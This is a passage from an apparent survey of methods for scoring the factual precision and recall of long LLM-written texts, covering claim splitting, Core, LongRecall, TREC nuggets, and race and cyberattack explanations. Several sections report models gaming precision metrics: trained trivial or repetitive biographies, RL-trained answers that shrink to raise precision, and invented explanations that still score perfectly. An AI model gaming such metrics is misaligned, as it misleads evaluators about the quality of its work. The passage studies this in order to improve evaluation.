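VeriScore's claims are almost all faithful, but they miss 44% of the checkable content, so the judge never checks that part for errors. DnD covers the most content, but it also extracts opinions, advice and claims that aren't in the text. Claimify has the best balance of faithfulness and coverage in this comparison, although its designers also chose the test.

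Occasional splitting mistakes seem to matter much less than these differences between methods. *VetScore* (2026), which presents an evaluator for answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 splits, 11 of which had problems, mostly minor. Correcting them by hand changed the score by an average of 0.07 in the affected examples and 0.006 across all 120.

### Claims that lose their context

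When a claim is taken out of its paragraph, it may be unclear who it is about. SAFE's rewriting step resolves pronouns, but a name isn't enough when two people share it. Gunjal and Durrett's medallist sentence comes from a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A judge that sees only "Ann Jansson was a medallist" can accept it because of a page about a different Ann Jansson.

Gunjal and Durrett therefore want "molecular" facts, which meet two conditions. A claim must mean the same thing on its own as it did in the text (decontextuality). Of the wordings that do this, it should use the one that the most documents would support (minimality). "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF makes the claim harder to confirm, because many pages about her won't mention her birthday.

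Their method first has GPT-4 identify the claim's subject, consider from its own knowledge whether other people share that name, and pick a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or birth year. GPT-4 then rewrites the claim with that detail. They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people with shared names. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on a page about the right person.

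Accuracy was 68.7% for bare atomic claims, 74.7% for molecular claims, and 76.2% for claims produced by a simple prompt to add context. Molecular claims did best on unsupported claims, but accuracy there was still only 38.8%, up from 22.4% for bare claims. In a hand check of 25 claims, 52% of the molecular versions added no more context than necessary, compared with 16% for the simple prompt.

Adding too much context to a claim also causes errors. "The album was released in 2018" might become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018", and a source that confirms the year but not the compilation would no longer support it. In a controlled test on 812 claims, Gunjal and Durrett found such harmful additions in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's rewriting prompt and 9.6% with the simple prompt. A biography can contain dozens of claims, so even these small shares can produce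 errors in a single biography.

The order of the steps has a large effect on the score. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, tried several orders on the biographies from Min and colleagues. The average score was 33.0% for claims without added context, 46.0% when a model added context after splitting, and 44.6% when it added context before splitting. The score rose to 61.5% when the model added context first and the judge then saw each claim beside the full rewritten sentence. The texts were the same each time, but the scores varied far more than in the comparison of six splitters.

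Repeated claims explain little of the 61.5%. Adding "Quentin Tarantino, the American filmmaker" to the start of every sentence makes splitting produce "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" repeatedly, and each copy counts as a success. But removing repeated and uninformative claims cut the number per biography from 45 to 24 and lowered the score only to 59.2%. The extra context may have helped the judge recognise true claims, or it may have led a small judge to accept claims too readily, and we can't tell which from the averages alone.

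Adding context before splitting produces claims similar to those people write. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared generated claims with human-written ones for 635 examples. The best setup used Gemini 3 Pro to add context and then split one sentence at a time, and it reached an F1 of 81.8%. This score measures word overlap, so it probably understates the agreement.

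Claimify discards a whole sentence, including any clear parts, if it is ambiguous and the surrounding text doesn't settle its meaning. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. At most 5.4% of sentences were discarded for this reason. Metropolitansky and Larson criticise Molecular Facts for forcing a choice of one reading in such cases and for relying on the model's stored knowledge, which can introduce new errors.

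They also propose a practical test for missing context: write a version of the claim with as much context as possible and see whether the verdict changes. For example, if John Smith was talking about electric vehicles and the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", evidence of his views on healthcare could wrongly count against the claim. With Google Search as the source of evidence, Claimify passed this test for 80.6% of its claims and the other three splitters for about 78%.

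### Repeated and trivial claims

Precision is easy to inflate. A biography that says "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small Mistral model to write this kind of text. One version produced trivia, such as that a person exists and has a name. Another repeated a single safe fact, such as a footballer's profession, in many wordings.

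Their remedy, Core, sits between the splitter and the judge. It gives each claim a weight and keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight:

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 if not

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i implies claim j or the reverse

w(c) = −log P(c | trivial facts)

The second line prevents Core from keeping two claims if one implies the other. It also requires a chosen share of the kept claims to follow from the sentences they came from. The weight measures how surprising a claim would be to someone who knew only trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person and breathes.

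Suppose a text about the medallist yields these five claims, and the year is wrong. The probabilities are invented, and the weights use natural logarithms.

| Claim | Supported? | Probability given trivial facts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| She won a medal at the European Athletics Championships | Yes | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| She won a medal | Yes | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| She competed in athletics | Yes | 0.1 | 2.3 |
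| She is a person | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| She won a medal in 1986 | No | 0.02 | 3.9 |

Plain precision is 4/5. Core keeps the first and last claims, because neither implies the other and their total weight of 10.8 is higher than that of any other permitted set, so precision falls to 1/2. If every claim weighed the same, Core could just as well keep "She won a medal" and "She competed in athletics", and precision would be 1.

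Core had a large effect on the Mistral biographies:

| Text | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary biographies | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Trivial biographies | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Repetitive biographies | 78.0 | 21.9 |

GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, got 82.2% after the same training in trivia. With Core it got 0.7%.

This is convincing evidence that plain precision rewards empty text and that Core stops two obvious tricks. It is weaker evidence that Core's scores are accurate, because Jiang and colleagues tested whether Core penalised bad text but did not compare its scores with human ones. Core also changes the scores of text that wasn't written to exploit the metric, sometimes by a lot. For ordinary answers to medical questions, scored with SAFE, precision fell from 83.4% to 71.3%.

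### Going below the claim

In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) think that atomic claims are still too coarse. "The man died of measles" includes both the death and its cause, so a judge's rejection doesn't show which part is wrong. Their method, QASemConsistency, turns each relation between an action and its participants or circumstances into a question and answer, such as "Who died? A man" and "How did someone die? From measles". This gives an average of 6.3 units per sentence, compared with 4.1 claims from FActScore's method.

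People can judge these units fairly consistently. Three annotators judged each of about 3,100 question-answer pairs, and their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was between 0.67 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Earlier projects reached 0.58 for whole sentences and 0.35 for highlighted words. For 27% of the actions, some pairs were supported and others weren't, a difference that a single judgment per action would miss.

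The score is harder to interpret. One news summary wrongly states that a man died of measles, that an inquest had already opened, and that the examination was trying to find out how he caught the disease. It scores 1/5 with FActScore's claims but 7/12 with the question-answer pairs, partly because the pairs include "Who died? A man" and "When was someone examined? Post-mortem". These are supported but close to the trivial claims that Core removes. The small units are clearly better for finding an error, but 7/12 seems generous for a summary that gets its main points wrong.

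On 16 pairs of biographies, the difference in scores correlated with people's preferences at 0.71 for QASemConsistency and 0.67 for FActScore, but Cattan and colleagues say this sample is too small to show which unit gives better overall scores. The wording of a unit also matters. When they turned the question-answer pairs into ordinary statements, one judge's accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points.

TriQua's compromise, a core statement with qualifiers, produces scores slightly closer to human scores than VeriScore's. When Liu and colleagues tested it on 157 ChatGPT biographies with five judge models, its average distance from the human score was 7.9 to 8.5 points, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. But the human score is based on FActScore's atomic facts, so the test partly measures how closely each method's way of splitting resembles FActScore's.

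### When the parts disagree with the whole

If a judge understands a sentence, its verdicts on the individual claims should be consistent with its verdict on the whole sentence. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) tested this with the same rules that *Atomic-SNLI* uses to combine verdicts. A sentence is supported only if all its claims are supported, and contradicted only if at least one is contradicted.

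Six language models judged 1,000 sentences whole and in parts, using only claims that the model itself had said followed from the sentence. The verdicts obeyed the consistency rules in 74.4% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 87.9% for GPT-4o, with the other four models in between. Newer judges may well do better. All six models were less consistent on sentences they had misjudged, so inconsistency was a useful warning of error. For Llama 3 70B, consistency was 89.5% when the verdict on the whole sentence was right and 46.3% when it was wrong.

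Combining verdicts on the individual claims into a verdict on the whole sentence made all six models 2 to 9 points less accurate. *Atomic-SNLI* found a similar result. Srikanth and Rudinger suggest that single claims can be harder to judge than the sentence. Splitting can also produce odd claims. For example, "two men cut grass by hand" was used to describe a father and daughter on a lawn mower. The sentence is wrong about both the men and the method, but it splits into six claims, including "There are two people" and "There is a method of cutting grass", and four of them are supported.

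The best size for a claim may depend on the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed splitting rules work poorly when some sentences contain many more facts than others. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes two systems that train the splitter to suit a particular judge, one of which improved fact-checking by up to 6.24 points of macro-F1. However, this makes scores from different judges harder to compare, because changing the judge also means changing the claims.

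### What two scores need in common

GPT-4's biographies scored 51.1% with the Russell-style prompt, and ChatGPT's scored 52.2% with FActScore's prompt. Someone who took these numbers from two different papers would conclude that ChatGPT was more accurate, although GPT-4 scored higher under both prompts.

To avoid this, both scores need the same splitting model, the same prompt (including its worked examples), the same judge, and the same filter, if any, for repeated, trivial, ambiguous or uncheckable claims. They also need the same rule for adding context, applied at the same stage, and the judge must see the same amount of surrounding text. When a score includes recall, the reference needs equally explicit splitting rules.

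Scoring also needs a rule for refusals, because a filter can remove them by accident. Wanner and colleagues recommend dropping claims that the original sentence does not support. With FActScore's prompt, this removed fewer than one claim per ChatGPT biography on average, yet it raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2% to 59.9%. This is probably because the released texts include refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which drop out of the average if the filter removes all their claims.

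Min and colleagues already recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims. A published score should also come with the share of claims that follow from the text and the share of the text's checkable content that the claims cover. It also helps to split a sample of the texts a second way and score it again. If two systems are three points apart and the second splitter reverses their order, the gap is very little evidence that one system is better. Publishing the claims and verdicts would let other researchers run that check themselves.

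## LongRecall and importance weights: measuring what is left out

Recall is harder to measure than precision because somebody has to list the claims a text should contain. SAFE's F1@K avoids that work but can't detect that a particular fact is missing.

The reference list of facts may be incomplete. A missing fact can make precision too low, but it can make recall too high, because a text that omits the fact isn't penalized. Giordano and Razniewski used 20 web pages per subject, which contained only 41% of the information in 200 pages.

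The list may also be too detailed. Suppose a reference about a physicist has 5 claims about her discoveries and 15 about her schools, hobbies and addresses. An answer that covers only the five discovery claims has a recall of 5/20, or 0.25, while one that covers ten of the minor claims and no discoveries gets 0.50.

Even with a good list, matching it to the prediction is difficult because a reference claim may follow only from several prediction claims together. "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in two sciences" follows from a claim about her physics prize and a claim about her chemistry prize, but not from either alone. A prediction with 20 claims has over a million combinations of claims, too many to check one by one.

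### How LongRecall finds matches

Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, use the ordinary definition of recall. Their contribution is a way of matching that shows the judge only a few claims at a time:

1. **Split.** A program splits the prediction into pieces of the same size as those in the reference. If the reference is a list of names with evidence for each, the prediction becomes a list of names with evidence. A language model then replaces pronouns with the names they stand for.
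2. **Narrow by wording.** For each reference claim, the program picks out the prediction claims that share enough words with it, allowing for small differences in spelling.
3. **Check.** A judge decides whether a candidate implies the reference claim. If there are several candidates, the judge can choose the best one or the smallest group that implies the claim together. If it finds a match, the reference claim counts as covered and the search stops.
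4. **Narrow by meaning.** If there is no match, the program looks for prediction claims with a similar meaning by comparing numerical representations of the text. It skips pairs that the judge has already rejected.
5. **Check again.** A reference claim that still has no match counts as left out.

In the paper's example, the reference lists four directors who influenced European cinema. The generated answer calls Federico Fellini "Il Maestro" and Ryszard Boleslawski "Richard Boleslavsky". It mentions Jean-Luc Godard only as an inspiration for a later director, and the Bergman it discusses is Ingmar's son. A simple search for names would miss the first two directors and accept the other two. All four verdicts would be wrong, but recall would still be 2/4, the correct score.

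### Gains over word matching and a holistic judge

Ardestani and colleagues tested LongRecall on 500 questions from QAMPARI and 500 from RoMQA, where each answer is a list of names with evidence from Wikipedia. They also used 200 answers from ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists in 32 fields, with answers in ordinary paragraphs.

The LongRecall paper compares its method with two simpler ones. The word-matching method looks for the reference name in the answer or, on ExpertQA, for a long enough run of shared characters. The holistic judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gets all the reference and prediction claims in one prompt and pairs them up. LongRecall ran with the same Gemini model and with Qwen 2.5 32B.

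The table gives each method's F1 score for detecting whether two claims match. The standard set has 900 pairs of claims, and the hard set has 300 pairs on which the methods disagreed.

| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA | QAMPARI, hard | RoMQA, hard | ExpertQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Holistic judge (Gemini) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
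| LongRecall (Gemini) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| LongRecall (Qwen) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

LongRecall scores best in every comparison, but the labels used to score the methods came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, not from people. Ardestani and colleagues themselves labelled 80 pairs from each of QAMPARI and ExpertQA, but none from RoMQA. Llama's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.87 and 0.82 respectively (Fleiss' kappa), about the same as their agreement with each other. Both test sets appear to contain only pairs that at least one method had accepted, so a match that every method missed could not lower any method's score.

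The holistic judge did badly on the two list datasets mainly because it accepted too many matches. It often matched a reference claim to itself, since both lists were in the prompt. Matches that only the holistic judge found made up 21% of all reference claims in QAMPARI and 27% in RoMQA, enough to inflate a recall score substantially. On ExpertQA, however, LongRecall with Gemini had almost as many unique matches as the holistic judge (844 against 923, out of 3,024 claims).

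Ardestani and colleagues didn't test an obvious alternative, in which a judge reads the whole prediction and answers a question about one reference claim at a time. This would avoid the self-matching without any narrowing. Their results therefore show that one overloaded prompt works poorly, but not that the extra steps are necessary.

In a check of 50 hard cases per dataset, the narrowing steps lost the right candidate in 2% to 4% of cases. Most errors came from the judge. Gemini wrongly accepted a match in 28% of cases on every dataset, but wrongly rejected none on QAMPARI and RoMQA and 6% on ExpertQA, so it would overstate recall. With Qwen as the judge, false matches would roughly cancel out missed matches, including those lost in the narrowing, because the two rates were within two points of each other on all three datasets.

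### Giving important claims more weight

LongRecall takes the reference as given and counts every claim in it equally. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the reference automatically and give each claim a weight:

1. A search retrieves documents about the question, for example from Wikipedia or Google.
2. A language model extracts facts from each passage, following VeriScore's method, and a program merges the duplicates.
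3. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and from 1 to 5 for salience (how central it is to the topic).
4. The two ratings are combined into a weight, and the least important facts can be dropped.
5. A judge decides whether the answer states or clearly implies each remaining fact. It can combine several claims but can't use outside knowledge.

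With r for relevance and s for salience, the formulas are:

w = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

Weighted recall = total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all the facts

Jafari and colleagues mostly set α and β to 1, so weights run from 0 to 2. A fact rated lowest on both scales has no effect on the score.

The medical refusals from the first worked example show what difference this makes. Suppose the question is why the model refuses medical questions, and a judge gives the four reference claims these invented ratings:

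| Reference claim | Relevance | Salience | Weight | In explanation A? | In explanation B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its developers fine-tuned it on refusals | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes | No |
| It refuses only in English | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | No | Yes |
| The training examples mention drug doses | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | No | No |
| It refuses medical questions | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| **Plain recall** | | | | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
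| **Weighted recall** | | | | 2.00/4.25 = 0.47 | 1.50/4.25 = 0.35 |

Explanation B describes the behavior accurately but doesn't say what caused it. It scores higher on plain recall, but A, which gives the cause, scores higher on weighted recall. The weighted ranking depends on the judge's ratings. If the judge also gave the claim about English two 5s, the total weight would be 5, and B would score higher, with 0.45 to A's 0.40.

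### What the scores say about models

Jafari and colleagues tested six models, all small or fairly old by now, and conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall and cover the few most important facts more reliably than the full set. All six had higher precision than recall on biographies and on LongForm, a set of prompts generated from existing documents. GPT-4o mini, for example, had 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall on LongForm. But on LongFact, three of the six had higher recall than precision, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (44.4% recall and 28.6% precision).

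The absolute numbers are hard to believe. GPT-4o mini's precision on biographies was 13.3%, while ChatGPT reached 58% on the same 183 names in Min and colleagues' 2023 human evaluation. The retrieved passages probably contained too little to confirm most true claims, in which case the reference lists drawn from them, which averaged 11.4 facts per biography, are incomplete too. In the prompt for extracting facts, Jafari and colleagues also ask for "something unusual about the topic", which seems a poor way to find what every answer should include. They report no human check of the facts, the ratings or the verdicts.

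Giordano and Razniewski's tests from September and October 2026 are better evidence that models do worse on recall than on precision. None of the 20 models they tested had a recall above 35%. GPT-5.4 had the best F1, with a precision of 67.1% and a recall of 26.4%.

Part of this gap reflects how many facts a model writes down rather than how many it can produce. When Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 for more facts per subject, its recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4%, but its precision fell from 65.9% to between 52% and 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at low reasoning effort and for 15 at high effort, and its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. Giordano and Razniewski's references also have no importance weights, so some of the omitted facts may not have been worth including.

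### Nuggets: vital and optional facts

Researchers who evaluate search systems have worked on this problem since at least 2003. That year the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluation exercises run by NIST, began using nuggets to score answers to questions such as "Who is Aaron Copland?" A nugget is a fact that an assessor can mark as present or absent in an answer. The assessor labels it "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is useful but optional.

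The human-written list for AARP, an American organization for older people, has four vital nuggets, including its 30 million members and the minimum age of 50. It also has five optional nuggets, two of which are repeats that differ only in using "for" or "from" before "product endorsements".

In the original scoring, only vital nuggets counted towards recall. Assessors found it impossible to list everything an answer said, so a length limit replaced precision. Each nugget, vital or not, allowed the answer 100 characters, and answers that exceeded their total allowance lost points.

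*Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) showed that this made scores unstable. The only vital nugget for the F-16 fighter jet was that the first ones were built in 1974, so an otherwise excellent answer without that date scored zero. The median score was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005.

Their solution borrowed from the pyramid method for summaries. Nine more people labelled the same nuggets, and each nugget's weight was the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest count for any nugget in that question. Recall is the total weight of the nuggets in the answer divided by the total weight of all the nuggets. Jafari and colleagues use the same formula, but with a judge's ratings instead of votes.

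Lin and Demner-Fushman compared system rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. Rankings from the official labels had an average tau of 0.88 to 0.92 with those from each of the other nine people, depending on the year. Rankings from the pooled weights had a tau of 0.93 to 0.94 with each person's. Some of that gain is automatic, because each person's own votes are in the pool. Adding a second assessor made a statistically significant difference, but adding more did not. TREC adopted the method in 2006, and Dang and Lin, in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, found that pooling judgments made the scores more stable there too.

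### Automating the nuggets

In 2024, TREC applied nuggets to systems that search a document collection and write an answer from what they find. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the software, AutoNuggetizer. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents in turn and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets. It labels each one vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20. GPT-4o then reads each answer and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. The main score is strict vital recall:

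Strict vital recall = fully supported vital nuggets / all vital nuggets

The score has no precision term, but answers can't be longer than 400 words, which limits padding.

NIST's assessors needed about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one question, or an hour to edit a machine-written draft. Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 system versions by their automatic scores and by the assessors' scores. The two rankings correlated at 0.89 (Kendall's tau) when assessors had edited drafts, and at 0.73 when they had written the nuggets from scratch. The second comparison used fewer questions (20 against 36), which may explain part of the difference.

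The agreement was much weaker for individual questions, where the average correlation between the two rankings of the answers was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the score and on how people had made the nuggets. Pradeep and colleagues say the automatic version is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. Letting people edit the nuggets and automating only the matching raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.66, so human effort seems more useful for editing the nuggets than for matching them.

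The 2025 exercise used longer questions with several parts. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, added a second score, the share of a question's parts for which the answer fully supports at least one nugget. An answer can't do well on this score by covering one part in detail and ignoring the rest.

The automatic judge was stricter than people in 2024 and more lenient in 2025. In 2024, GPT-4o marked 27% of edited nuggets as fully supported, while people marked 36%. In 2025, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same 20 sets of answers averaged about 0.34 on strict vital recall with automatic matching and 0.25 when people did the matching. The nuggets were identical in each comparison. Recall scores from different judges therefore can't be compared, even when both judges rank the systems sensibly.

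### Does recall only measure resemblance to the reference?

Two experts who explain the same event will choose different facts. If one expert's text is the reference, the other's may score low on recall even if it leaves out nothing important. A critic could say that recall measures how closely a text matches one author's choice of facts.

The TREC results suggest that this is a serious problem for individual texts and a smaller one for averages. Ten people's opinions about which nuggets were vital produced similar rankings of systems, but all ten labelled the same list. Pradeep and colleagues' comparison is a harder test because the list changed too. Across many questions, the ranking stayed mostly the same. On a single question, the correlation was 0.66 when only the matching changed and 0.49 when the list changed as well. A single reference is therefore not a reliable way to tell which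 of two explanations of one event is more complete.

The objection is weaker when the reference is a complete record of what happened, since nobody chose which facts to include. It is stronger when a language model wrote the list. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out that a competent system can reproduce or approximate a language model's nuggets. It could then score well by guessing them.

The usual remedy is to pool several references, and *The Pyramid Method* (2007) argues that more than one human summary is needed. A pooled list is less likely to miss something important, but it is also longer, so plain recall falls for every text that isn't equally long. It therefore needs either weights or the pyramid method's comparison with the best possible text of the same size.

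Even a carefully prepared list leaves a lot out. In another TREC exercise, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), assessors compared 24,399 sentences from generated reports with human-curated nuggets and found that only 39% mentioned one. Some of the other sentences were surely padding, but some may have contained useful information missing from the list.

Importance weights reduce the penalty for leaving out trivial details that one author included. They can't restore a missing fact, and they reflect the opinion of a person or a model. Lin and Demner-Fushman's results suggest that two raters give most of the benefit of ten, so adding a second rater is an easy improvement. The same weights can also be applied to precision, as in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), so that an error about something central lowers the score more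 than an error about a detail.

Reporting recall separately for each class of importance also helps. If only the fine-tuning claim in the example is vital, explanation A covers 1 of 1 vital claims and 0 of 3 optional ones, and explanation B covers 0 of 1 and 2 of 3. Readers can see that B missed the cause without accepting any particular weights. The counts should appear beside the percentages, because a vital recall of 0% or 100% may depend on a single claim, as it did with the F-16.

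## Race strategy and cyberattacks: explanations checked against known facts

Precision and recall are hard to interpret when the reference is incomplete, but some events leave a nearly complete record. Timing systems log every lap of a motor race, and researchers who stage a cyberattack can write down each step. Two studies from 2026 use such records to score explanations. One checks each claim separately, and the other gives each explanation a single mark out of five.

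### The race record

In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana had language models explain decisions from Formula 1 races, mostly about when a driver stopped for new tyres. In an undercut, a driver stops before a rival and tries to get ahead on fresh tyres. In an overcut, the driver stays out longer than the rival. The models had to explain each decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese, using only the relevant timing data they were given.

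Fixed rules turn the timing data from 157 races into lists of the facts a good explanation should include. The list for an undercut or overcut has five facts: the lap on which each of the two drivers stopped, the type of move, whether it worked, and how much time it gained.

A language model then extracts only eight types of claim from each explanation: pit lap, change of tyre compound, number of stops, compound used between stops, finishing position, undercut or overcut, outcome, and time gained. Ordinary code, rather than a judge model, compares each claim with the record and labels it supported, contradicted or "unverifiable", Santillana's word for unsupported. Precision is the share of all extracted claims, including unverifiable ones, that are supported. Recall is the share of the listed facts that the explanation states correctly.

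Suppose there are five known facts about an undercut, and one explanation gives only a correct pit lap. Its precision is 1.0, but its recall is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33. A second explanation covers all five facts and gets one wrong, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. Ranking by precision alone would put the first explanation ahead, although it doesn't mention whether the undercut worked.

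### Precision alone rewards saying little

Santillana tested six leading models on a sample of 207 decisions. These are the Portuguese results, in order of precision:

| Model | Claims per explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.4 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.4 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
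| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.3 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.7 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Adding recall moves Claude from last place to first and Grok from first to last. Claude's rise is convincing because it leads on F1 by 0.18. Grok's fall is less convincing because it leads on precision by only 0.001, and the bottom five models are within 0.04 of each other on F1. The paper's abstract highlights that the most precise model ranks last on F1, but this is true only in Portuguese. In English and Spanish, the most precise model ranks second.

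Small gaps in precision look unreliable here. Gemini's English precision is 0.824 in the main results, third among the five models other than Claude, but 0.901 in a separate comparison of extraction methods, the highest of the five. Santillana doesn't explain the difference.

Short answers don't fully explain the low recall either. GPT-5.5 made 5.9 claims per English explanation and covered 53% of the listed facts. A small Llama model, which Santillana had trained on template explanations that state those facts, made 5.6 claims and covered 97%. Many of GPT-5.5's claims evidently repeated earlier ones or gave details that weren't on the list.

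Santillana then asked five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Grok's recall fell from 0.84 to 0.27 while its precision stayed at 0.88, so precision alone would not have shown the drop. Lower recall is a strange response to a request for more facts, and a scoring fault may have contributed. Santillana reports that failed extractions had at one point counted as zero, which lowered recall until a rerun with retries.

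*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner example. Eight models listed the steps of a staged attack on a Windows network, and their lists were compared with 26 steps that people had found in the logs. Every step the models reported was real, so all eight had a precision of 100%, but GPT-5 mini found 12 of the steps and Claude Sonnet 4 found 25. Precision therefore couldn't distinguish between the models, though this was only one attack.

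The problem gets worse when developers train a model to raise its precision. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a small Qwen model its main reward only if a judge found every claim in an answer supported. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2, so the number of correct claims fell from about 4.8 to 2.7. This happened even though the reward included a small penalty for thin answers. A variant in which the judge read a summary of the model's reasoning did better, with 8.0 claims per biography, of which 75.7%, or about 6.1, were correct. Training for precision therefore doesn't have to reduce the amount of correct information, but precision can't show whether it has.

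A model can raise its precision without saying less. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model trained for precision alone wrote more supported claims than before, but some were less relevant to the question.

Rewarding recall alone causes the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cover a checklist of desired points. Its answers became longer and included more false or unnecessary material, and on medical questions a judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time. Adding precision to the reward raised that rate to 68.0%, with similar coverage of the checklist.

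### The driver who pitted first

In an example from Santillana, GPT-5.4 mini explains Max Verstappen's attempted overcut on George Russell. The briefing opens with the claim that the overcut "did not work as the decisive move" because Russell pitted first, but then gives the pit laps as 12 for Verstappen and 13 for Russell, which means Verstappen pitted first.

The checker found eight claims in the briefing. It confirmed six, including both pit laps, and marked one as contradicted, so precision was 6/8, or 0.75. The contradicted claim was that the move had failed, when it had worked. The briefing based this conclusion on a false statement about who pitted first, which the checker missed because none of its eight claim types covers the order of the stops. Counting that statement as a ninth, contradicted claim would lower precision to 6/9, or 0.67.

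A model can also give an entirely invented reason without losing precision. One model had to explain how a driver held off a faster car for two laps. The data included the names of the two drivers and the fact that this defence protected a teammate. The model identified the teammate as Verstappen and connected the episode to a title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the explanation still received a perfect precision score.

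Code can surely compare lap numbers reliably, but the step that extracts claims needs its own check. The systems ranked in the same order when a model from a different company extracted the claims. On 120 explanations, however, the scores correlated at only 0.55 with those of a separate judge model, and Santillana leaves a comparison with human ratings to future work.

### One mark for a whole explanation

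Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, used a looser method that doesn't need claim types. They gave five models, all now fairly old, computer logs from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some with only harmless activity. The models had to find the attacks and explain what they had flagged.

For each attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the recorded steps and a standard description of the technique into one paragraph. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, took this paragraph as true (the premise) and rated how fully it entails the model's explanation (the hypothesis), from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Its instructions were to raise the score for real attack behavior and traces such as malicious file names, and to lower it for contradictions and irrelevant details.

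Average marks ranged from 3.79 for deciding whether an alert was a real attack to 4.64 for lateral movement, in which an attacker gets from one machine to another. But the judge saw only explanations of attacks that the models had correctly detected. The table combines the lateral-movement marks with the detection results from the study's two datasets:

| Model | Attacks found, of 24 | Average mark |
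|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 5.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 4.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 4.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 4.00 |

GPT-5 has a perfect average because it gave very good explanations of the few attacks it found. The average has the same flaw as precision, since it leaves out attacks the model missed just as precision leaves out missing facts. It also leaves out explanations of false alarms. On one of the datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless sections of log as attacks, and its explanations of them had no effect on its average.

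Two of the researchers checked the judge by rating 30 pairs of premise and explanation. Agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa) was 0.409 between the two people and 0.575 between the judge and their consensus. In both comparisons, 93.3% of ratings were within one point of each other. A judge that always answered 4 would be within one point of every rating from 3 to 5, so this figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The judge's ratings were on average 0.2 points lower than the human ones, so it doesn't seem to be generally lenient. Anand and colleagues call the method reasonably reliable. That may be fair for averages over many explanations, but a one-point difference between two individual explanations means very little when the experts agree so loosely with each other.

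### What the single mark leaves out, and what it saves

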